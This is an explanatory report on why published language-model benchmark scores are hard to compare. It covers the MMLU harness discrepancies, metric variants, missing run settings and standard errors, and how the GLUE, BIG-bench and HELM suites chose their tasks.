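# Fragmented Language Benchmarks and the Design of Common, Extensible Evaluation Suites

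## Benchmarks, suites and harnesses

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. A large enough model trained in this way can answer questions, translate and write software. Developers and outside testers measure such models by giving them questions or tasks with checkable answers. They have built thousands of collections of these tests, but they run them and record the results in different ways, so readers often cannot compare two published scores even when both carry the same label. A common evaluation suite is meant to address this by giving many models the same tests under the same rules. Its maintainers also try to keep old results usable as they add tests, languages and newer models.

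### One question, from item to leaderboard

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Developers were reporting MMLU scores for virtually every language model when Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) appeared. One MMLU question on US foreign policy is "How did the 2008 financial crisis affect America's international reputation?" It has four options, and the correct one, A, is that the crisis damaged support for the American political and economic model. The question, its options and the answer key make up an item, and the dataset is the full set of items.

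Hugging Face's post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how testing software handles this item. The software first turns it into a prompt, the text that the model receives. In MMLU's original code, the prompt has a line introducing multiple-choice questions about US foreign policy, then the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". Five solved questions usually come before the question to show the model the expected form, so testers call this a five-shot prompt.

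From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A tester can compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and take the highest as the model's answer. Alternatively, the tester can let the model write a response and look for a letter in the text, a step called answer extraction. The choice of method can determine whether the answer is marked correct. In a hypothetical example from Hugging Face, a model's most probable next word is "Zygote", but it ranks the correct letter above the other three. The model scores 1 if the software compares only the four letters and 0 if the software reads what the model writes. Models that reason at length before answering need the written method, and the software then typically finds the final letter with a regular expression (a search pattern), as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is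 hard* explains.

Each item now has a score s of 1 or 0, and the accuracy over n items is

accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

Even a simple average can be calculated in two ways. If a model gets 90% of 100 items right in one subject and 50% of 300 items in another, the average over items is 60%, while the average of the two subject scores is 70%. AI 800-3, a statistical report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from expected accuracy on similar questions in general. The second figure carries extra uncertainty because the set could have contained different questions.

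Accuracy is a metric, a rule that turns outputs into a number. Other metrics are easier to misunderstand, such as F1, a standard measure that combines precision and recall. *Is NLP Ready for Standardization?* (Aufrant, 2022) works through a five-word text containing a two-word personal name and a one-word place name. The system marks only the first word of the person's name, and it marks the place together with the word after it. The F1 score is 60 when counted word by word, because three of the five labels are right, but 0 when counted by whole names, because neither name is marked correctly.

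A benchmark is a dataset together with a metric and rules for running the test. The test procedure is everything about a run except the model and the items: prompt wording, the number of solved examples, answer extraction, sampling settings (which control how random the output is), tools and budget. A suite is a set of benchmarks run and reported together under common rules. A harness is the software that sends items to a model, collects the answers and scores them, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores. In 2023, for example, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard used a harness from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI to run a suite of four benchmarks, including MMLU, and displayed the ranking on a web page.

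Other sources use these terms differently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation protocol" for roughly what this report calls a test procedure, and "evaluation" for a single set of tasks that others call a benchmark. In Ruder's *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* (2021), a benchmark may contain several datasets and a way to aggregate performance on them, so the term also covers whole suites.

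### How testing reached its present form

Search researchers faced the problem of scattered tests decades before large language models existed. In the 1960s, the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and colleagues at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, set out to learn how best to index technical papers. They assembled 1,400 documents and 225 requests, as Voorhees (2007) recounts in *TREC*, and recorded which documents were relevant to each request. Any group could use such a test collection to score a retrieval system in the laboratory by checking whether it ranked relevant documents above the rest. Researchers had begun sharing data slightly earlier. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Bill Highleyman was mailing a dataset of handwritten characters to other researchers around 1959.

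Soboroff's *Shared Data and Community Evaluations* reports that other organisations built collections through the 1980s, each with its own quirks and bugs and none much larger than 10,000 documents. Voorhees writes that by 1990 some groups used the same collections, but there was no concerted effort to agree on common data and measures or to compare results across systems.

In their survey of 25 years of evaluation, Church and Hestness (2019) recall that Charles Wayne restarted American government funding for speech and language research in the mid-1980s, after an AI bust, by emphasising evaluation. They say no other sort of programme could have won support. DARPA, the US defence research agency, established as a norm what *The Benchmarking Epistemology* calls the Common Task Framework, in which researchers work on one concrete problem and report accuracy on an evaluation set instead of making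 grand claims. In 1991 DARPA asked NIST for a large collection of texts to search. NIST also proposed a workshop, which began in 1992 as the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC).

In a TREC cycle, NIST releases documents and topics, participants send back ranked lists, and human judges decide which documents are relevant. The judges cannot read up to a million documents for each of 50 topics, so they read a pool, usually the top 100 documents from each participant, and the scoring treats everything outside the pool as irrelevant. The judgments remain available for scoring systems that did not take part. NIST later ran similar series for speaker recognition, from 1996, and machine translation, from 2001 (NIST, *Benchmark Tests*). It still uses this approach. In July 2026 it launched a programme that tests AI models on sequestered data, with common metrics and scoring (NIST, 2026).

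Outside these campaigns, the change came later. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior researchers recall a small community in which people showed toy demonstrations and colleagues judged them by eye. Benchmarks took over in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as the field grew too large to rely on personal trust and statistical models replaced hand-written rules.

University groups then produced the large single-task datasets of the neural-network period. In SQuAD, a system answers questions about a passage, and in SNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers normally trained a system for one of these tasks and reported its score on it. Multi-task suites, beginning in 2018 with GLUE and its nine English tasks, tested whether one model could do several tasks. Ruder notes that models passed the human score on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 within about a year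 of release, whereas this took more than 15 years on older benchmarks for handwritten digits and telephone speech.

General-purpose models are not tied to one task and can take every test without further training. Test builders responded with MMLU, Stanford's broad suite HELM, and BIG-bench, to which 442 researchers contributed 204 tasks. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 283 benchmarks and describes them as only a representative selection. Earlier systems learned a task from training examples, but a general-purpose model has to infer it from the prompt, so the tester's wording and examples now affect the measurement. Official guidance on such choices is recent, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied a draft guide in January 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to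 emerge".

### Four kinds of fragmentation

Researchers use the word fragmentation for several different troubles, and a repair for one may leave the others untouched.

Two groups may test different tasks. Before GLUE, a paper on sentiment (whether a film review is favourable) and a paper on entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) could describe about equally good systems but share no score by which to compare them. Ni and colleagues describe the systems of that time as strong on narrow tasks but unable to carry knowledge from one to another. The field lacked an agreed list of tasks, and better software would not have solved that problem.

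Groups that agree on the task may still choose different datasets for it. Cross-document coreference resolution, for example, means finding which phrases in separate documents refer to the same event or thing. *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets* (2026) reports that the datasets for this task differ in their annotation guidelines and in whether they mark events, entities or both. A higher score on one of them may reflect only an easier definition of the task. Turkish has a milder form of this problem, because its datasets lack a standard division into training and test parts. *TabiBERT* (2025) reports that recent studies have therefore used ad hoc datasets or made their own divisions. Two papers can thus name the same dataset but test on different items.

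With the dataset fixed, the procedure can still differ. Hugging Face began looking into MMLU in 2023 because the LLaMA model scored much lower on its leaderboard than in the paper that introduced the model. Its staff ran the same dataset through three pieces of code:

| Model | Original MMLU code | HELM | EleutherAI harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
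| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters, and HELM compared the letter that the model wrote with the key. The harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, including both letter and text, by summing the log probabilities of their tokens. LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by eight points under the original code but trails it by four under the harness. No fixed correction could convert one set of scores into another, because LLaMA-65B loses 15 points under the harness while GPT-NeoX-20B, which starts close to the 25% expected from guessing, gains seven.

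Prompt wording has since become less important on simple tests. Epoch AI found four different prompts in four popular code libraries for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. When it varied prompts and sampling settings for one open model, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within ordinary variation for a test this small. The scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and lets it work in repeated steps, matters much more. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

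Results can also diverge after a run, in how people record them. In *MMLU reproducibility issue* (2023), a discussion thread, a user reports running the leaderboard's published command. The output file lacked the summary entry found in the leaderboard's files, and averaging the subject scores did not give the number in that entry. The maintainers replied that they processed the files further with their own code and that the web page computed the displayed average. An outsider using the same model, dataset and harness therefore still could not match the records. Every Eval Ever, a shared format for result records, addresses this problem. Researchers have paid little attention to reporting. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and assigned 24 of them to concerns about reporting, compared with 102 for metrics.

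### Unified, extensible and longitudinal

*BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of language resources for India, calls for "unified and extensible benchmark suites that support longitudinal evaluation". A suite can meet one of these three demands but fail another.

A suite is unified if all the models being compared are tested on the same items, with the same procedure, scoring and record format. It is extensible if its maintainers can add a task, a language or a model without making the existing results useless. It is longitudinal if a reader can compare scores from different years and attribute the difference to the models.

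TREC was unified within each year, since all participants in a track worked on the same documents and topics. It was also extensible, because volunteers could propose new tracks. Its scores were not longitudinal, because each year's collection was different and a rise in the average could mean that the topics had become easier. To compare years, the developers of the SMART retrieval system kept a frozen copy of their entry from each of the first eight years and ran every copy on every collection. Voorhees reports that the latest versions scored about twice as high as the earliest on each collection. This showed that the field had improved, but it required 64 runs of preserved software. The evidence also came from a single family of systems, though its results tracked those of the other systems each year.

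Keeping a longitudinal record conflicts with keeping a test informative. This has been a problem in school testing for decades. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils, and its content has to follow what schools teach. Yet Shepard (2022) writes in *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* that "to measure change, assessments must stay the same". NAEP therefore runs two programmes. One has followed long-term trends since the early 1970s and the other follows current curricula, and NAEP warns that their results are not directly comparable. When the trend test needed a new format in 2004, NAEP gave pupils both the old and new versions that year to connect the two series. Shepard prefers small, frequent revisions, arguing that comparisons between neighbouring rounds matter more than comparisons across many decades and that an outdated test can hide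 real progress.

Language benchmarks are under more pressure to change than school tests. School curricula shift over decades, but GLUE could no longer separate the best models after about a year, and published items can enter the training data of later models. Ruder proposed a versioned, community-run collection that regularly adds harder datasets and drops or down-weights those on which models have reached human performance. Readers could use the version numbers to see which scores belong together, but they still couldn't directly compare a score from version 1 with one from version 5.

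Adding a benchmark to a suite can also make comparisons of average scores misleading. Suppose an older model scored 80, 70 and 60 on a suite of three benchmarks, for an average of 70. The maintainers then add a hard fourth benchmark, and a newer model scores 82, 72, 62 and 30. The newer model's average is only 61.5, even though it scored higher than the older model on each of the three original benchmarks.

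Correcting a procedure creates similar work. After the MMLU investigation, EleutherAI's contributors changed the harness so that its numbers matched those of the original code. New leaderboard scores would then agree with published ones, but the existing scores came from the old procedure, so Hugging Face had to rerun all the models.

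## Checking whether published scores can be compared

A team planning a common suite usually starts by looking at existing scores. Reusing them can avoid new runs, but two models' scores are comparable only if they come from the same benchmark, run under similar conditions. Often the benchmarks differ, and even when they match, the published record may not give the conditions.

### Thousands of benchmarks and a few favourites

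Several large counts of benchmarks come from Papers With Code, a website where volunteers and software collected datasets and results from machine learning papers. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) found 4,384 datasets there in June 2021, covering images and other data as well as text. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) counted 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, of which 1,318 tested language. Only 661 of the language benchmarks, about half, had results from three or more points in time.

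Some benchmarks in the other half may have been used more than it seems. For 20 datasets, Ott and colleagues sampled 365 of the citing papers and estimated that the website held only about a third of the record-setting results. They still think many benchmarks failed to find users.

Researchers concentrate on a small share of the available language datasets. The most popular 10% appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined. Older datasets have had more time to appear in papers, so Ott and colleagues also looked separately at datasets with first results in 2018. Among those, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the rest combined.

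Koch and colleagues measured the same tendency within each task, such as sentiment analysis, using the Gini coefficient. Economists use this number to describe inequality of income. If papers on a task use n datasets, and xᵢ is the number of times they use dataset i, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σⱼ xⱼ).

Multiplying the result by n/(n − 1) corrects for small samples. The corrected coefficient is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with ten datasets would reach that figure if researchers used one of them 64 times and each of the others four times.

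The same arithmetic shows how concentration can grow even as new datasets appear. Suppose researchers on this task publish ten more datasets, each used once. The number of datasets doubles, but the coefficient rises from 0.60 to 0.69 because nearly all the work still uses the popular older datasets. Koch and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Most task communities created more datasets than they borrowed from other tasks, but they used their own datasets less than the borrowed ones. Researchers win recognition by beating earlier results, so they have less reason to use a new dataset, which has few results to beat.

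Dataset use became more concentrated between 2015 and 2020, even after Koch and colleagues controlled for the size and age of each task. The trend was weaker in language processing, where its direction depended on how they set up the statistical model. Language researchers also built more of their own datasets. In more than half of language tasks, at least 76% of the datasets had been built for that task, compared with 53% in computer vision. The origins of popular datasets were even more concentrated, with twelve institutions having introduced the datasets behind over half of all recorded uses.

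Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 neglected ones. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, and none of the neglected ones did. The popular datasets also served more tasks and more often contained several smaller benchmarks. The comparison covered only 40 datasets and was not an experiment, so it cannot show that a leaderboard attracts users.

Developers of large models have added to the variety of benchmarks. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found 190 different benchmarks in 61 documents that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. To find benchmarks with sustained use, they kept only those that appeared in at least five reports and dropped any whose scoring or data splits were unclear.

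*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent collection. By May 2026 it had gathered about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks into one shared format. The 25 most common benchmarks account for about a quarter of the results, or roughly 2,300 each, while the other 2,248 average about 76 each.

These totals overstate the number of distinct tests and models. Many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. The most common "benchmark" in the collection is a data feed from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines scores from several tests with prices and response times. The list of most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". A team that reuses such data has to merge duplicate names before counting tests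 or models.

### How empty the score table is

A score table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assembled one to estimate the abilities of models that had taken different tests. Their table had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, so the share of filled cells was

1,324 / (179 × 38) = 1,324 / 6,802 = 19.5%.

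The average model had scores on between seven and eight of the 38 benchmarks. That average was lower before Ho and colleagues removed every model with scores on three or fewer.

Two models can be compared directly only on benchmarks that both have been run on. If the filled cells were scattered at random, a pair of models would share about 1.4 benchmarks on average (38 × 0.195²). Real tables are less random because testers such as Epoch AI run many of the same models on each of their own benchmarks. Overlap is therefore good among models from the same period but poor between models from different periods, and long-term comparisons depend on overlap between periods.

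Ho and colleagues compared benchmark scores with the testing organisation METR's estimates of how long a task each model can complete. They had to leave out 20 of the 38 benchmarks because fewer than five models had both a score on the benchmark and a METR estimate.

A table of every model against every benchmark in the Every Eval Ever collection would have more than 50 million cells. The collection's 230,000 results could fill at most 0.5% of them, although the share would be somewhat higher if duplicate names were merged. Many of the benchmarks are specialised, so nobody needs every cell filled, but a team cannot assume that a large archive will contain the comparisons it wants.

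### A checklist for two scores with the same name

When both cells are filled, the next job is to find out whether the two numbers measure the same thing.

| Check | What to find out about both scores |
|---|---|
| Data version and split | Did the testers use the same release of the dataset, the same part of it and the same items? |
| Prompt and shots | Did the models get the same instructions and solved examples? If they worked as agents, did they have the same scaffold and budget? |
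| Scoring rule | How did the software turn the output into an answer and decide whether it was correct? |
| Metric definition | Which variant of the metric did the testers use, and is a higher value better? |
| Serving platform | Which version of the model did they run, and on what service or software? |
| Sampling error | How many items and repeated runs is each score based on? |

Even a single organisation can publish scores for the same benchmark that are based on different data. Stanford CRFM reports MMLU scores on two leaderboards, HELM Lite and HELM MMLU. HELM Lite covers only five subjects, including abstract algebra and econometrics, while HELM MMLU covers all 57. Stanford CRFM notes that a model's two scores often differ. Comparing the number of questions is a quick first check, because a score from five subjects uses far fewer.

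Differences in the prompt can change which model appears to be ahead. A Google blog post compared Gemini Ultra's MMLU score of 90.04% with the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. GPT-4 had answered in the usual five-shot format, but Google had used a more elaborate method in which Gemini reasons before it answers. In the five-shot format, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4.

For agents, the scaffold can have an even larger effect. CORE-Bench Hard asks an agent to reproduce the computational results of scientific papers. In records that Batzner and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 77.8% with the Claude Code scaffold, and the older Claude Opus 4.1 scores 42.2%. With the CORE-Agent scaffold, Opus 4.5 scores 42.2% and Opus 4.1 scores 51.1%. A table that listed only models and scores could therefore show either model ahead, depending on which scaffold was used.

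### Scoring rules: how LLaMA-65B got both 63.7 and 48.8

In Hugging Face's 2023 investigation, LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% on MMLU with HELM but 48.8% with the January 2023 version of EleutherAI's harness, although both runs used the same questions and gave the model five solved examples.

The first difference between the runs is in the prompt. The harness left out HELM's opening line about the subject and added the word "Choices:" before the options. Hugging Face describes these differences as seemingly small.

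The larger difference is in the scoring. HELM checks the letter that the model writes, while the old harness scored each option by the summed log probabilities of its letter and full text:

option score = log p(letter) + log p(first token of the text) + … + log p(last token).

Every added token makes this sum lower, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. The question about the 2008 financial crisis shows how this can matter. The correct option, A, has twelve words, while option D, about the use of the dollar, has eight. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.6 and the letter D a probability of 0.1. Suppose also that each word is one token and has a probability of 0.5. Then

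- option A scores ln 0.6 + 12 ln 0.5 = −8.8
- option D scores ln 0.1 + 8 ln 0.5 = −7.8

HELM would mark the model right, because A is by far the most probable letter. The harness would score D above A and mark the model wrong. Testers can reduce this effect by dividing each sum by its number of tokens, which gives −0.68 for A and −0.87 for D, so A again scores higher.

Hugging Face did not test the prompt and the scoring rule separately, so its results do not show how much of the 15-point gap each one caused. LLaMA-65B scored almost the same with HELM, which reads the letter the model generates, as with the original MMLU code, which compares the letters' probabilities. The choice between these two methods therefore hardly affected this model's score and does not explain the gap.

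The results for weaker models suggest that scoring the full text mattered. Falcon-7B scored 25.4% with the original code, about what guessing would give, but 35.0% with the harness. RedPajama-INCITE-7B rose from 26.9% to 34.0%. These models had probably not learned to connect letters with options but could still assign a higher probability to the text of a correct answer. Because strong models lost points and weak ones gained them, the gap between the best and worst of the eight models that Hugging Face tested was 38 points with the original code but 19 with the harness.

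Hugging Face points out that someone who had trained a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B might have tested it with the harness, seen 48.8%, compared that with the published score and wrongly concluded that the training had gone wrong.

EleutherAI later changed its MMLU code, so results from before and after the change can carry the same benchmark and harness names. To compare scores, a reader also needs the harness version. The problem extends beyond these three programs. IBM Research reports that more than two dozen harnesses exist and that scores for nominally identical tests can differ by as much as 20 points.

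### Metric definitions: perplexity per token and per word

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower values are better. Researchers often use it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. To calculate it, they add up the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They divide the total by a count N and take the exponential:

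perplexity = exp(total loss / N).

N can be the number of tokens or the number of words. Batzner and colleagues compared the two on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The evaluation scripts for GPTQ, a compression method, divide the total loss by the number of tokens, while EleutherAI's harness reports perplexity per word and per byte. The last column below can be calculated from the other two because the total loss is the same whichever count is used.

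| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word | Implied tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 | 1.28 |
| OPT divided by Llama | 2.0 | 1.4 | |

OPT's perplexity is twice as high as Llama's when measured per token, but only 1.4 times as high when measured per word. The ratios differ because Llama splits the same text into more tokens, which spreads its total loss over more tokens and lowers the average. Perplexity per word is a fairer way to compare these two models because the number of words does not depend on how a model splits the text.

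Researchers can compare a model with a compressed copy of itself using either per-token or per-word scores, as long as both scores use the same unit. If a researcher took Llama's published 5.47 per token as the baseline but measured the compressed copy per word, the copy would score at least 8.79 even if compression had done no harm.

Many other metrics have variants that go by one name. ROUGE, for example, scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and authors can report it as precision, recall or F1. Suppose a summary has five words, the reference has ten, and four words match. Precision is 0.80 (4/5), recall is 0.40 (4/10), and F1 is 0.53. An author could publish any of these as "ROUGE-1".

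In *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2022) found 812 different metric names on Papers With Code. They merged synonyms and variants by hand, which left 187 metrics, but could not match 271 of the names to any metric. Many of the entries for ROUGE and for BLEU, a similar metric from machine translation, did not state the variant. They recommend giving the full name, such as "ROUGE-1 F1", along with the formula and the code.

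Even the direction of a metric can be uncertain. Ott and colleagues found 87 metrics for which higher values counted as better on some benchmarks and worse on others. They attributed these inconsistencies to errors in the data and corrected them by hand.

### Serving platforms and sampling error

A model's name does not always identify the version a tester ran. According to Stanford CRFM, the papers that introduced GPT-4 and PaLM 2 reported tests of internal versions that outsiders could not use. Companies also limit what outsiders can do with the public versions. Anthropic's service rejected HELM's standard prompt for Claude 2 because it was not in the required dialogue format. For Claude 3, the service did not provide the token probabilities that the original MMLU scoring needs.

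Stanford CRFM ran 25 models through HELM and compared their MMLU scores with those the developers had reported. The scores differed by up to 5.0 points. All eight models available only through a company's service scored lower on HELM than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. Of the 17 models with downloadable weights, 13 scored slightly higher on HELM, and the average difference was half a point. Claude 2.1 scored higher than Qwen1.5-72B in the developers' figures (78.5 to 77.5) but lower on HELM (73.5 to 77.4).

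This does not prove that the companies inflated their scores, because they may have used prompts that suited their models better, and HELM's format may have disadvantaged some models. Claude 3, for example, tended to answer in full sentences until Stanford CRFM told it to give only one letter. Whatever the cause, a table that mixes developers' scores with outside reruns would favour the models whose scores came from their developers.

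The last check is whether the difference between two scores is larger than chance would produce. For an accuracy s on n items, the usual approximation of the standard error, which Akhtar and colleagues also take as their starting point, is

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n).

A score of 75% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond has a standard error of 3.1 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √(3.1² + 3.1²), or about 4.4 points, so two models would have to differ by about 8.5 points for the gap to pass the usual 95% threshold. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so LLaMA-65B's score has a standard error of 0.4 points, and chance cannot explain a 15-point gap.

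This calculation treats the two results as independent. If both models answered the same items, a tester can compare them more precisely by looking only at the items that exactly one model got right. This requires the results for individual items, which published averages do not provide. Suppose that on GPQA-Diamond only the first model is right on 20 questions and only the second is right on 10. The difference is 10/198, or 5.1 points, and its standard error is about 2.7 points instead of 4.4.

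Adding test items reduces only this kind of error. It does not help if two testers used different prompts or scoring rules, and a very large test can then make a meaningless difference look certain.

### Rerunning HELM with the same recipe

Public code and settings should make all of these checks easier. Batzner and colleagues tested how much they help by rerunning part of HELM, for which Stanford had released prompts, outputs and scores. They ran three models of about seven billion parameters (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen benchmarks. This gave 42 pairs of official and local results, whose scores they compared item by item.

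They matched the items by their content instead of the identification numbers in the files. They computed a hash, a short code derived from the content, for each prompt and its correct answer, and paired the items whose hashes agreed. This worked for 39 of the 42 pairs, and most of the scores then matched.

All three failures came from Entity-Matching, a benchmark in which a model decides whether two product listings describe the same product. The official and local runs each had 1,000 items with the same identification numbers, but none of the items were the same, so matching them by number would have compared answers to unrelated questions. HELM builds a table of candidate pairs, draws a sample from it with a fixed random seed and numbers the items by position. A newer version of pandas, a data-processing library, put the rows of the table in a different order, so the same seed selected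 different pairs. Batzner and colleagues confirmed this by running HELM with both versions of pandas.

On a reasoning benchmark called SyntheticReasoning-Natural, the official and local runs used the same items but gave Pythia different scores. The answers in the official files were empty, and all scored zero. HELM's recipe set the software to stop at the first line break. In the official run, which apparently went through the hosting company Together AI, Pythia's answers began with a line break, so the software removed all the text. The local run used Hugging Face's software and produced non-empty answers, some of them correct. The official zero resulted from how that run handled line breaks and is weak evidence about Pythia's reasoning.

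WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, had a more ordinary cause of disagreement. About 92% of its item scores matched for each model. Its recipe draws answers at random from the model's probabilities, so two runs can differ even when nothing has gone wrong. If a model has a chance p of scoring on an item, two independent runs agree on that item with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If p = 0.04 for every item, for example, the expected agreement is 92.3%. The actual runs fit this model only roughly, because the official files kept one answer per question and the local files kept five. Still, a disagreement rate of 8% does not indicate an error on this benchmark, although it would on a benchmark whose answers don't vary at random.

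Smaller differences remained on other benchmarks, mostly for Pythia, and Batzner and colleagues could not determine why. IBM Research concluded in its account of the work that the results mostly agreed. This is encouraging for reusing scores, but the comparison covered fairly small models and single-question tests, with unusually complete records.

### How often the settings are missing

Most published scores come with much less information. In more than 98% of the rows that Batzner and colleagues collected, the inference platform (the service that ran the model) was missing or marked as unknown. Some of these gaps are harmless, because a tester who runs a model on local machines should record the software instead. But 71% of the rows came from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and papers often omit such details.

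The rate looks better if each source format counts equally, which keeps a few large sources from dominating. On this average over 31 formats, 27% of records included the platform, 23% included the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and 23% included the maximum answer length. Only 30% included the number of items or samples behind a score, so in most cases a reader could not calculate a standard error from the record alone. Every record included the model's name, and 96% included a source for the data.

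The easiest checklist items to confirm are therefore the least likely to reveal a problem. In the MMLU case, both scores came from the same model and dataset, and Hugging Face found the cause of the difference only because it could read and run all three programs. For a score without public code or item-level answers, a team would have to ask the original tester for the missing settings or rerun the model.

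## Choosing the tasks of a common suite

A team that cannot rely on existing scores has to choose tasks and then run the models itself. Suite builders have chosen tasks by collecting existing datasets, inviting anyone to contribute, or listing what they wanted to measure before looking for data.

### Collecting existing datasets: decaNLP, GLUE and SuperGLUE

In 2018 McCann and colleagues combined ten existing datasets into decaNLP, the Natural Language Decathlon. They rewrote every example as a question about a piece of text. For translation, the text is an English sentence and the question asks for the German version. Other tasks include sentiment analysis, summarisation, dialogue and turning a question into a database query. A single model had to do all ten tasks, and its total was the sum of the ten scores. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022)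 list decaNLP among the pioneering examples of treating every task as text in and text out, as testers of general-purpose models now do.

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, came out the same year with a simpler interface. Each of its nine tasks asks for a label or a number for one sentence or a pair of sentences, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. Four of the nine are forms of entailment, and GLUE created two of those by converting SQuAD's reading questions and a set of pronoun puzzles into sentence pairs. Any system that could process two sentences could therefore run on the whole suite, but the format excluded every task that requires writing.

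After models caught up with the human score on GLUE, its creators built SuperGLUE. They asked other researchers for proposals, received about 30 and settled on eight tasks, two of them from GLUE. They looked for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but systems at the time could not, and dropped candidates on which a baseline system already did well.

Collecting existing tasks is quick, because other people have already written the items and published results to compare with. But the builders can choose only from what exists, and the finished suite doesn't show what is missing. GLUE, for example, is named for general language understanding, but its tasks consist of classifying or rating English sentences. Choosing tasks because current systems fail at them also ties a suite to those systems' weaknesses, which later models may not share.

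### Inviting contributions: BIG-bench

Researchers proposed tasks for BIG-bench on GitHub, where other contributors reviewed them. Most proposals were files of questions and answers, and some were programs that interact with the model over several turns. The organisers wanted tasks that models of the time could not do. The resulting 204 tasks include finding a checkmate in one move and guessing a film from a row of emoji.

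An open call draws on knowledge that no small team has and produces tasks that few planners would have thought of. But its coverage depends on who volunteers. If thirty contributors each submit a logic puzzle and one submits a task on medical records, the average over tasks will mostly measure puzzle-solving. Reviewers can reject a faulty puzzle, but they have less reason to reject a sound one just for being one of many. BIG-bench is also large enough to be expensive to run, so its organisers picked 24 tasks for a smaller version, BIG-bench Lite.

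### Starting from a taxonomy: HELM

Liang and colleagues group BIG-bench with SuperGLUE as collections of datasets, usually with accuracy as the metric. For their own suite, HELM, they first described what a suite could contain. They call each use case a scenario and define it by its task, domain and language. The domain covers the kind of text, when it was written, and who wrote it or appears in it. They include scenarios such as answering English questions about doctors' present-day clinical notes and detecting toxic language in Arabic tweets from Egypt.

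To list the tasks, they took the subject tracks of ACL 2022, a major conference on language processing, and wrote down the standard tasks in each. They removed those that did not suit English text-only models, such as translation. They also removed tasks that ordinary users rarely meet directly, such as parsing and entailment. Entailment therefore fills four of GLUE's nine places but none of HELM's core ones. Five tasks remained, and Liang and colleagues added a mixed category for unusual kinds of text classification. They then chose datasets to fill the six categories:

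| Task | Core scenarios | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Natural Questions (with and without documents), NarrativeQA, QuAC, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU, BoolQ | 9 |
| Information retrieval | MS MARCO (two versions) | 2 |
| Summarisation | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM | 2 |
| Sentiment analysis | IMDB | 1 |
| Toxicity detection | CivilComments | 1 |
| Other text classification | RAFT | 1 |

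On these 16 scenarios, HELM measures seven things:

- accuracy
- calibration, or whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time
- robustness, or accuracy after changes such as typing errors
- fairness, including accuracy after a change of dialect
- social bias in the model's output
- toxic language in the output
- efficiency, or the time and computing that the model needs

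Earlier suites tended to test qualities other than accuracy on separate datasets, if at all. HELM measures them on the same scenarios as accuracy wherever it can, covering 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and metric. This can reveal weaknesses that accuracy alone doesn't show. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA at 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% when the testers altered the text. Another 26 scenarios test particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and the copying of copyrighted text.

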